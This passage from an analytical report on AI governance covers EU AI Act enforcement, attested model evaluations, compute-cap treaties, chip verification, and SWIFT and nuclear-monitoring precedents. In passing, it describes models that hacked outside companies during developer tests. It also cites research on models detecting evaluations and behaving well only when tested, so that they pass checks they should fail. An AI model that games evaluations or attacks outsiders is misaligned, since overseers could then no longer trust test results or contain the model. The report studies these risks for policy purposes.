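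The Act may not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8), reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer sells a model or puts it into service, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A model that hacks a working company does affect the real world, but neither developer intended its models to attack outsiders, so the exception fits poorly.

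The Commission may have a better argument under the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Pistillo reads the Act and the code together as extending that duty to development before release. This argument is easier to make about a model that the company was already selling, or later sold, than about one it never released.

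Pistillo also argues that the Act can cover systems that a company uses only internally, unless it built and uses them purely for scientific research. But the relevant wording refers to a company's own use "in the Union", so it may do little to cover experiments run elsewhere, such as in San Francisco. If the Commission wins the dispute, it will be able to examine how companies contain their models during development; otherwise, most of its power will begin when a model goes on sale.

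### What the voluntary work supplied

The voluntary pipeline and the statute contributed different parts of this power.

| | Voluntary work | Only the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Question sets, hacking exercises, shared software such as Inspect | A legal reason to run them without the company's agreement |
| People | Institute staff and private evaluators who have worked with unreleased models | The power to appoint experts whom the company did not choose |
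| Access | Secure accounts, confidentiality terms and a habit of testing before release | A right to weights, code and employees' tools |
| Reporting | Results for the company, some public summaries, the reports required by the code | Fines for false or incomplete answers |
| Consequences | Whatever the company decides | Restriction, withdrawal, recall and fines |

The European Commission's legal powers don't depend on earlier voluntary testing, but it would have trouble using them without the experience that testing provided. Agence Europe reported before August that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. The Commission wants to fund a European evaluation capacity and expects it to be working in 2027. Until then, it depends heavily on people who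 learned to evaluate models through voluntary agreements.

That experience can also count against them. When the Commission appoints an expert, the new regulation requires it to consider any contracts the expert had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator who has just spent a year testing Claude for Anthropic may know more about Claude than anyone else outside the company but be a doubtful choice to investigate it.

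The EU adopted the enforcement powers in 2024, a year before companies signed the code, and every signatory could see when the Commission's powers would begin, so this was hardly function creep. The American export order is closer to what critics fear, because the government repurposed an export law to withdraw a model by letter and on short notice.

### Proving that a test result is genuine

A regulator that relies on a test result needs to know that the company sells the same model that the evaluators tested. A company could submit a cautious version and then release a more capable one. Rival governments would have the same worry about each other's results. Cryptography can deal with much of this problem:

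1. The developer runs the model's weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different set of weights that matches it. By handing over the fingerprint, the developer commits to one model without revealing it.
2. The evaluator makes a similar fingerprint of the test questions, adding a secret random number so that the developer can't check guesses against it.
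3. A protected area of a processor, which neither side can look into, loads the weights and the questions and checks both fingerprints. It then runs the test. The developer doesn't see the questions, and the evaluator can't copy the weights.
4. The processor signs a record of the two fingerprints, the testing software, the score and the date. The record also includes a new random number from the evaluator, so the developer can't present an old result as a new one.
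5. The regulator checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the model the company is serving to customers. The machines that serve the model can supply this through attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 inside a protected area of trusted hardware. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) uses a mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware, but producing the proof takes far more computing than running the test.

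A signed result proves which model got which score, but not that the test was any good. The fingerprint has to cover the model's instructions, tools and safety filters as well as its weights, since a model behaves differently when any of these change. If a company removes a filter after the test, the weights stay the same but the product is more dangerous.

### Turning a pass into a permit

Once a regulator can recognize a tested model by its fingerprint, it could keep a list of the fingerprints of models that have passed and forbid companies to serve any others. Cloud providers could check the list before they load a model. Chips could enforce it too if they had the kind of operating license Petrie proposed in 2025, which can be limited to particular models.

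The legal change would be larger than the technical one. In Europe today, a model goes on sale unless the Commission objects, whereas a permit system would keep it off the market until the regulator approved it. An understaffed office could then block releases by being slow. An office with three teams, each needing 30 days per model, could test about 36 models a year. Even a small update changes a model's fingerprint, so a company that updates its model every week would need about 52 tests a year, more than the whole office could carry out. The regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new test, and that decision would give it more power and attract lobbying.

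A permit also works much better for models that companies run on their own servers than for models with downloadable weights. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening, but nobody can recall downloaded weights from thousands of private computers. A regulator could still punish companies that used those weights openly.

### What the tests can miss

Testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that it isn't. Someone may find a better way of prompting it a month later. Rare failures are a problem even for simple tests. If a model produces no harmful answers in *n* independent attempts, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about

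3 / *n*

After 3,000 attempts with no harmful answer, the true rate could therefore still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that received ten million similar requests a day would give about 10,000 harmful answers. The formula also assumes that users behave like the testers, which is not true of determined attackers.

Models can also distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass one it should fail, and the result would still carry a valid signature. Realistic test material helps, and comparing test results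 with records of ordinary use would too, but this makes evaluation more intrusive.

Control over release doesn't stop training, which is a larger limit for anyone who wants to halt AI development. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company that can't sell its newest model can still use it, including to help build the next one. The lost income would eventually make large training runs harder to pay for, but a rich company or a government could wait a long time. The American order of June 2026 restricted development slightly more, because it cut off Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers.

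Control over access to a big market still gives regulators strong influence over companies. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3 percent would cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, more than €9 billion. A company could avoid the rules by leaving Europe, but it would lose many paying customers. A laboratory that sells nothing in Europe has much less to lose, and a secret military project has no product to withdraw from the market.

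### When voluntary tests replace rules

Some people fear that voluntary testing will lead to licensing, while those who want binding rules worry that it will make such rules less likely. Legislators may think the problem is under control if companies already let governments test their models. But the companies still decide which models the testers see, for how long, and what happens afterwards. An institute that can lose its access at any time also has a reason to soften its public criticism.

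OpenAI proposed a trade of this sort to California in August 2025. The state would treat a company as complying with its rules if the company had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. A voluntary agreement would then have taken the place of a state law. In Britain, the government elected in July 2024 promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Having a respected testing institute may have made that delay easier to defend, although ministers also wanted to stay close to the United States.

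There is also evidence on the other side. Europe used its voluntary code to prepare companies for rules that were already law. XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic, one of the most regular participants in voluntary testing, as saying after the June order that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", through a statutory process based on technical facts. Mills reports that Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who introduced the American AI Security Act, presented it as a direct response to the administration's voluntary approach.

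## Draft agreements that plan for a halt

Keeping a model off the market does not stop its developer from training the next one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, wants governments to be able to stop the training too. In 2024 MIRI made it its goal to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, because it believes that AI smarter than humans would otherwise destroy humanity. Its researchers largely agree with the critics about what verification infrastructure makes possible, and they want it for that reason.

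### An off switch before any decision to use it

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, concede that too few people yet agree that a halt is needed. They ask governments to "preserve the option to halt" by building what they call an off switch. The off switch consists of all the technology, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to stop dangerous AI projects around the world, possibly for decades.

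They argue that a halt may one day be necessary, that preparing for it takes a long time, and that preparing doesn't commit anyone to a halt. People who doubt that AI threatens human survival could therefore support the preparations, which would also help against terrorists who use AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter version for general readers, likewise recommends that governments start with the off switch if a halt isn't politically feasible yet.

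A switch for halting AI development would be latent enforcement capacity, built deliberately. Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity can stop AI development if it decides to, but humanity as a whole would not control the switch. They name the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible holders, and leave the choice to further research. Someone who would trust the Security Council with this power might not trust an American president, so it is a lot to ask people to support the switch before they know who would control it.

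Barnett and Scher also rate four possible futures by their risks. One of these risks is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| | Loss of control over AI | Misuse by criminals or terrorists | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
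| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are judgments rather than measurements, but people who favor the off switch still rated it no better on lock-in than light regulation. MIRI's 2026 summary, however, calls the risk of lock-in relatively low if countries build the switch together.

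### MIRI's draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is far more detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote 15 articles with a commentary on each, and they describe the numbers as best guesses.

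| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP |
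| Clusters faster than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which American developers had to report a training run in 2023, and DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times the limit. The cluster limit of sixteen H100s is also low. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that the chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The US rule on rented chips starts at about 758 H100s.

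Member states would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of their chips, with locations, types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

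The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. A technical body would run the inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but the two Council members could amend it without them.

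Because a medium-sized training run needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, either country could refuse every such run in the world, including those in the other's territory. Their vetoes also weaken enforcement. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site requires the Council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own soil. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations alongside the official inspections.

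If any government, including one that never joined, built superintelligence or prepared to, member states could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on its AI hardware. A member could leave after 12 months' notice but would gain little by leaving, because it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked if it resumed the forbidden work. The agreement has no end date, although Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving the relevant safety problems.

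The draft lists remote deactivation as only one of several methods the technical body might choose, so none of this depends on a remote switch. The commentary mentions mutual kill switches and jointly issued operating licenses as optional ways to discourage withdrawal. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the basic remedy would be to turn them off and keep checking that they stayed off.

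An appendix describes how states might reach such an agreement in stages. They would begin by tracking chips and sharing limited information, later notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. Scher and colleagues call this path hypothetical, but elsewhere they recommend that governments start work now on location verification and on chip features for remote licensing. People who see location checks as a step toward a halt are therefore right about some of the checks' supporters, but this is little evidence about the motives of members of Congress who want to catch smugglers.

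### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill with similar aims in September 2026. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements to the same end, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office.

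MIRI's draft reserves the term "superintelligence" for AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, also includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet the Act's broader definition. If a court agreed, the permanent ban would apply to them instead of the temporary pause.

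Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. If it did pass, the government could enforce much of it with ordinary police work. An earlier bill from Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would impose a moratorium on building new data centers, which a local building inspector could enforce, until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI.

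### How other states would check a halt

An international halt is harder to check, because each government has to convince rivals that it has stopped. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: preventing forbidden use of chips that inspectors know about, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips.

For known chips, physical access can replace much of the technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could immediately start counting chips in data centers and installing cameras to make sure none leave. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the cables between chips is a promising approach. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates to its parameters, while chips that answer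 users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, for instance, 128 chips, but only a slow connection from each group to the outside.

Suppose the connection carries 1 megabyte per second, which is enough for 250,000 tokens of text per second at four bytes per token. A full set of updates for a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte, so sending it once would take more than 11 days. An ordinary training run needs thousands of such exchanges. The method requires no access to anyone's code and only minor changes to existing technology. But it wouldn't be enough to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's, because 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without using any chips outside the group.

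Inspectors could also ask for a log of everything the chips have done and rerun random pieces of it on a small cluster that both sides trust. If 5 percent of the log were false, and every false piece failed when rerun, checking 60 pieces would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But a clever cheat might write code that passes these partial reruns, and Scher and Thiergart admit a cluster trusted by both sides would be hard to build.

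*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six separate layers of evidence because each method has weaknesses. A state that defeated one layer would still have to get past the others.

| Layer | Works with existing chips? | Main difficulty | Could it also stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Partly; some chips may need replacing | States may not trust the manufacturer | Yes, if the chip refuses unapproved software |
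| Taps on the cables between chips | Some versions | Matching the traffic to the declared work | Not if the tap only copies data; a flexHEG processor could block it |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus reruns | Yes | Faked logs; no trusted cluster yet | No |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Everyone involved may be loyal | No |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | People can lie | No |
| National intelligence | Yes | Other states can't easily check it | No |

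Baker and colleagues warn against relying too readily on verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Only the chip features and some of the taps can also enforce rules. States could verify a treaty with the other four layers and simple taps, without giving anyone a remote switch. Each government would shut down its own data centers while the others watched. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only four include kill switches.

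Koopmanschap and Barten expect new chips to be manageable for some years because few factories can make them and states could stop production if monitoring failed. They are much less confident that hidden chips can be found. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment unusual for a building its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. These figures rest largely on one study, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

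That leaves a large gap in MIRI's plan. At the speeds its draft assumes, 1,000 hidden H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than 12 days. Sales records would help, since Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tries to hide them.

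The draft agreement's timetable allows one day to find clusters above 10,000 H100s, ten days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. Yet Article V gives states only 120 days to locate and declare them all.

Preparation time depends mostly on how much access states allow. Inspections can begin at once, and intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centers are. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips, but they expect most other methods to need years of research. Scher and colleagues expect chips that inspectors could reliably monitor from a distance to take two to five years to develop. Upgrading existing chips would then take another one to two years if states already knew where those chips were, while replacing them with new ones might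 take four years.

### What states can already do

The reply that states can already coerce developers without any new systems works best for large data centers on their own territory.

| What a state can do now | Where this falls short | What the new systems would add |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a data center or make its owner report | Sites in other countries | Reach: inspectors and registers abroad |
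| Seize the chips | The state has to find them and deal with each owner | Speed: a list of sites, or licenses that expire |
| Cut the electricity | Everything at the site stops, including harmless services | Precision: training stops and other work continues |
| Ban chip exports | Chips already abroad keep running | Reach: monitoring or locks on those chips |
| Station inspectors at every site | The number of staff grows with the number of sites | Lower cost: sensors and automated checks |

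Scher and colleagues point out that the American government could take over data centers by eminent domain if it paid the owners. Cutting off a site's electricity would be even simpler, unless the site has its own generators. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide.

Ordinary inspection methods would require far more people if they covered small data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power that about 100 H100s need. Many of these don't run AI. If each site had two resident inspectors, as US nuclear power plants do, the large sites would need 670 to 2,650 inspectors, and all sites above 0.1 megawatts would need 20,000 to 60,000.

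A treaty is also meant to show each government that the other has stopped, which existing powers do little to accomplish. If the United States closed its large data centers this month, Chinese officials would have little evidence that other American chips weren't still training models, so they would have less reason to stop. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a lone American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Inspections and registers would therefore matter even if both governments could fully halt their own developers.

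### Misuse and unpreparedness

People who discuss these systems disagree about whether it is worse for governments to have a power that someone may abuse or to lack that power in an emergency. Their views fall roughly into three groups.

| | On misuse | On being unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development (MIRI) | Uncontrolled development could give a handful of people far more power than a treaty would | Waiting makes the necessary controls more intrusive |
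| Build capacity now, decide on rules later (O'Gara and colleagues, CNAS) | Engineers can build in privacy and limits if they start early | A crisis leaves no time to develop and test hardware |
| Oppose both (Thierer, Kellerman) | Whoever runs the controls can turn them on critics, competitors or other countries | Governments can already act against the largest data centers |

Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse the registers, training monitoring and researcher tracking they propose. They answer that without an agreement, a company may build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. But this comparison applies only if those people can control the superintelligence, which MIRI thinks is unlikely. MIRI's case for accepting the risk of tyranny therefore depends on the risk of extinction, and someone who considers extinction very improbable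 has little reason to let a council of two governments veto medium-sized training runs.

MIRI has a better argument about timing. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to monitor how people use it as well as what developers train. Better algorithms also mean that inspectors have to find smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is feasible or desirable. A state that wants to avoid intrusive controls therefore has some reason to accept lighter ones early.

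Supporters of building capacity first don't have to settle how dangerous AI is. Baker and colleagues expect early research to determine whether future governments can choose among well-tested tools or only a few immature ones. Tools developed in a hurry would probably have the weakest protections against abuse. But the engineers who build these protections can't bind the officials who later write the rules, and a government that builds a complete system may leave it to a less moderate successor.

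Opponents can argue that some unpreparedness is a safeguard. A halt that requires thousands of inspectors, court orders and cooperation from many countries will happen only if a great many people think it necessary, while one that requires only a refusal to renew licenses could follow from a false alarm. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that false alarms could be costly. The argument works well for a brief emergency at known data centers, which governments can handle with existing powers. It is weaker for a halt that must last for years and include rival states, because those powers would not let governments find small clusters abroad or give rivals much confidence in each other.

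How much governments need to prepare in advance depends on how long they would have between a convincing warning and the danger. In a year, they could register most large clusters and send inspectors without having built anything beforehand, but if they had only a month, they would need to know already where the chips were. MIRI doubts that there will necessarily be a warning at all. Having a register and trained inspectors already in place would save much of the time needed to respond. Neither could be used to switch off chips remotely, so they are easier to defend than operating licenses as preparation for an uncertain emergency. A government with bad intentions could still use the register to find out which buildings to send the police to.

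## SWIFT and nuclear test monitoring as precedents

AI verification is too new for anyone to know how governments will use it in 20 years, but two older systems offer some evidence. Banks built the messaging network SWIFT in the 1970s to send each other payment instructions. The US Treasury began searching its records after 2001, and the European Union used it to cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian banks in 2022. In the late 1990s, governments began building a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear tests. It has detected several tests, but nobody has been able to use it to stop one.

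### How banks came to depend on SWIFT

SWIFT, short for the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a Belgian cooperative owned by financial institutions. It carries messages but does not move money. When a company in Turkey pays a supplier in Japan, its bank sends a SWIFT message with the amount, names and account numbers, and the banks then adjust the accounts they keep with one another. SWIFT confirms who sent the message and records it. Banks could send the same instructions by telephone or email, but they would have to check each one by hand.

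Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, trace SWIFT to banks' fear of depending on a competitor. The bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system, and other American and European banks founded SWIFT in 1973 to avoid having to use it. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. European competition officials unintentionally increased dependence on SWIFT in 1997, when they treated it as a monopoly and made it admit more kinds of institution.

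A small rival has trouble competing with such a network. The number of pairs that can exchange messages among *n* members is

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

so 11,000 members form about 60 million pairs. A rival with half as many members would connect only a quarter as many pairs, and a bank that joined it would still need SWIFT to reach everyone else.

### Six demands and SWIFT's answers

| Year | Demand | Legal order | SWIFT's answer |
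|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | An intergovernmental body against money laundering asked for payment records | None | Refused |
| From 2001 | The US Treasury wanted records for terrorism investigations | Subpoenas from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) | Complied and negotiated limits |
| 2012 | The EU wanted sanctioned Iranian banks off the network | A decision and a regulation by the Council, where EU governments vote | Complied within two days |
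| 2014 | Outsiders wanted Russian and Israeli banks off the network | None | Refused |
| 2018 | The United States wanted Iranian banks off again | None in Europe, but the US threatened to sanction SWIFT | Suspended some of the banks |
| 2022 | The EU wanted seven Russian banks off | A Council regulation | Complied |

SWIFT refused to share its data with investigators until someone could compel it to. In 1992 it responded to a request by arguing that it resembled a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks for records. Its former chief executive Lenny Schrank later recalled that the request first made SWIFT "think the unthinkable", that authorities might want its data.

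### Subpoenas for the records

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, OFAC sent SWIFT administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that an agency can issue without a judge's approval. The Federal Register's *Publication of U.S./EU Exchange of Letters and Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Representations* (2007) cites Executive Order 13224, which President Bush had signed that September, as their legal basis. SWIFT was a Belgian company, but it kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia. The order covered any person or organization in the United States, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so OFAC could demand the Virginia copy without asking anyone in Europe.

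SWIFT put up little resistance at first. Privacy International's *Pulling a Swift one* cites then Treasury Secretary John Snow's account that the first subpoenas were narrow. SWIFT replied that it could not search for individual records and offered all of them. A system that could handle narrow requests would have disclosed much less, which is an argument for building such limits into AI verification before any government asks for data.

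About two years later, SWIFT's executives wanted more than spoken assurances. SWIFT (2007) lists the limits the company obtained. Treasury staff could search only for people or organizations with an identified link to terrorism, and could not use the data to investigate tax evasion or ordinary money laundering. SWIFT's own auditors reviewed every query on site. These are strong safeguards for a secret program, though most of the people in the records didn't know about the program or its safeguards.

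Newspapers revealed the program in June 2006. Belgian and European privacy authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken EU data protection rules. SWIFT disputed this, and the Belgian public prosecutor took no action. In 2007 the EU acknowledged in a letter that the Treasury had authority to subpoena the data.

SWIFT then arranged for messages between European banks to stay on European servers from January 2010. The European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010) explains that this would have ended American access to much of the data, so the United States asked the EU for a new agreement. EU governments approved a temporary one on November 30, 2009, one day before the European Parliament gained the power to veto it, as the German broadcaster DW noted. Parliament vetoed it anyway, by 378 votes to 196, according to Hunton's *European Parliament rejects the SWIFT agreement*. Five months later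 it accepted a revised version, which SWIFT's *EU reaches political accord on EU-US Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Agreement* (2010) describes as covering data held in Europe. Europol, the EU's police agency, now checks each American request. Moving the servers thus gave European legislators a say in the terms on which American access continued.

### From an unprecedented step to a routine one

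OFAC's access to SWIFT's records did not let it stop anyone from using the network. The power to cut off banks came from separate pressure over Iran's nuclear program. In January 2012, a group led by American diplomats accused SWIFT of helping Iran pay for the program. In February, the US Senate Banking Committee approved language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. On March 15, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) prohibited companies from supplying "specialised financial messaging services" to Iranian banks already under EU sanctions.

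SWIFT (2012) called the disconnection of Iranian banks "extraordinary and unprecedented" and said it would take effect on March 17. Iran's foreign minister later made regaining access a priority in nuclear negotiations. Many of the banks rejoined in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program.

Outsiders had asked SWIFT to cut off Israel, and Russia over Ukraine. SWIFT (2014) answered that it would not disconnect anyone because of political pressure, and that only governments could decide on sanctions. Four years later it did roughly what it had ruled out, suspending some Iranian banks' access to its messaging system after the United States left the Iran agreement and warned SWIFT that it could face sanctions itself. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reports that the EU had tried to stop SWIFT from complying by using its blocking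 statute, a law against obeying certain foreign sanctions. SWIFT calls the suspension "regrettable" and says it was for the stability of the financial system, without mentioning the US threat.

This is the most worrying of the six cases for anyone who relies on the law to limit a system. SWIFT's home jurisdiction had not ordered it to disconnect the banks and had legislated against obeying the American order to do so. But SWIFT's member banks needed access to dollars, which American sanctions could have put at risk.

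The Russian case in 2022 was legally simpler. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022), adopted on March 1, listed seven Russian banks and gave messaging companies until March 12 to stop serving them and their majority-owned Russian subsidiaries. It left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, through which European companies paid for gas. European governments were reluctant to block payments they needed. The EU added Sberbank in June.

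EU governments have used the power more freely since then. They cut off 32 more Russian banks in July 2026, according to BlackSeaNews' *ЕС ввел санкции против Московской биржи*. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed removing about 60 others in November. The July measures also let the EU ban transactions with countries that host cryptocurrency platforms Russia uses to evade sanctions. InternetUA's *ЄС може відключати від SWIFT країни, через які Росія обходить санкції* (2026) quotes a Commission spokeswoman as saying such a ban would in effect exclude a whole country from SWIFT, though the EU had not yet used it.

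SWIFT considered the step unprecedented in 2012, but 14 years later the EU takes it against dozens of banks at a time. This supports the claim that compulsion gets easier once a system, a legal formula and some experience exist. But the war in Ukraine also gave European governments a much stronger motive than they had in 2012, so the earlier precedent explains only part of the change.

### Watching a hub and closing it

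Farrell and Newman use SWIFT to explain weaponized interdependence. Businesses build networks for efficiency, and new users tend to join where most others already are, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs. A state with power over a hub can read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which a few guards can watch every inmate. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

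They set three conditions:

1. The network must have one or a few hubs that users cannot easily avoid. Oil markets, for example, have too many buyers and sellers to offer a single point of control.
2. The state must have legal or physical jurisdiction over a hub. States that share jurisdiction usually have to act together.
3. The state must have suitable laws and agencies, and its political norms must allow it to use them this way.

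The third condition explains why states with similar advantages behave differently. The United States had OFAC and could demand SWIFT's records on its own. The EU had no equivalent office and could act against a bank only when all its governments agreed. On the internet, the United States had jurisdiction over many of the largest companies and data centers, and its intelligence agencies copied a great deal of traffic. But successive administrations mostly did not order companies to cut foreigners off, because they lacked the legal tools and thought an open internet served American interests.

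*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the term to cover any "actor" that exploits its position in a network, which could include a company. Nvidia would qualify when it refuses to supply neoclouds that won't install its monitoring software.

The main criticism is about how long such power lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose account of interdependence Farrell and Newman challenge, expected imbalances between states to shrink as new hubs filled the gaps. If so, a government that uses a hub against others gradually destroys its own advantage. Farrell and Newman agree that targets will look for alternatives, and cite China's push to make its own chips after the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2018. They disagree mostly about speed, because they think established hubs resist change for a long time.

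Later evidence supports both sides. China's payment system CIPS had 75 direct participants in January 2022, shortly before the EU cut the first Russian banks off from SWIFT. *الصين توسع شبكة المدفوعات عبر الحدود بشكل متزايد* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that it had 211 at the end of August 2026 and that about 5,300 banking institutions in 192 countries and regions make payments through it. Many of these institutions also belong to SWIFT and still use it to send their messages, so the figures overstate how independent CIPS is. China is also building other routes. *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform* (Li, 2026) describes a service for payments in China's official digital currency, and *China Takes on Swift With New Cross-Border Payment System* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports preparations for the commercial launch of another platform, mBridge.

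America's allies did much worse. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to let Europeans trade with Iran without American interference. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. The networks that have grown belong to a state with a huge economy and a strong reason to fear being cut off, and even they haven't replaced SWIFT.

Losing access to SWIFT also doesn't guarantee that a country will comply. Iran negotiated, but it was under many other sanctions too, and Russia kept fighting in Ukraine. The EU has kept adding to the list of banks it cuts off, which suggests that each cut-off leaves ways around it, presumably because payments move to banks that are still connected.

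### Sensors for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only after 44 named countries with nuclear reactors or research programs have ratified it, and nine have not. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The signatories set up a commission in Vienna to build the treaty's monitoring network anyway, and more than 300 of its 337 planned facilities are working.

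| Type | Number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low sounds in the air |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sounds in the oceans |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at about half of them, gases |
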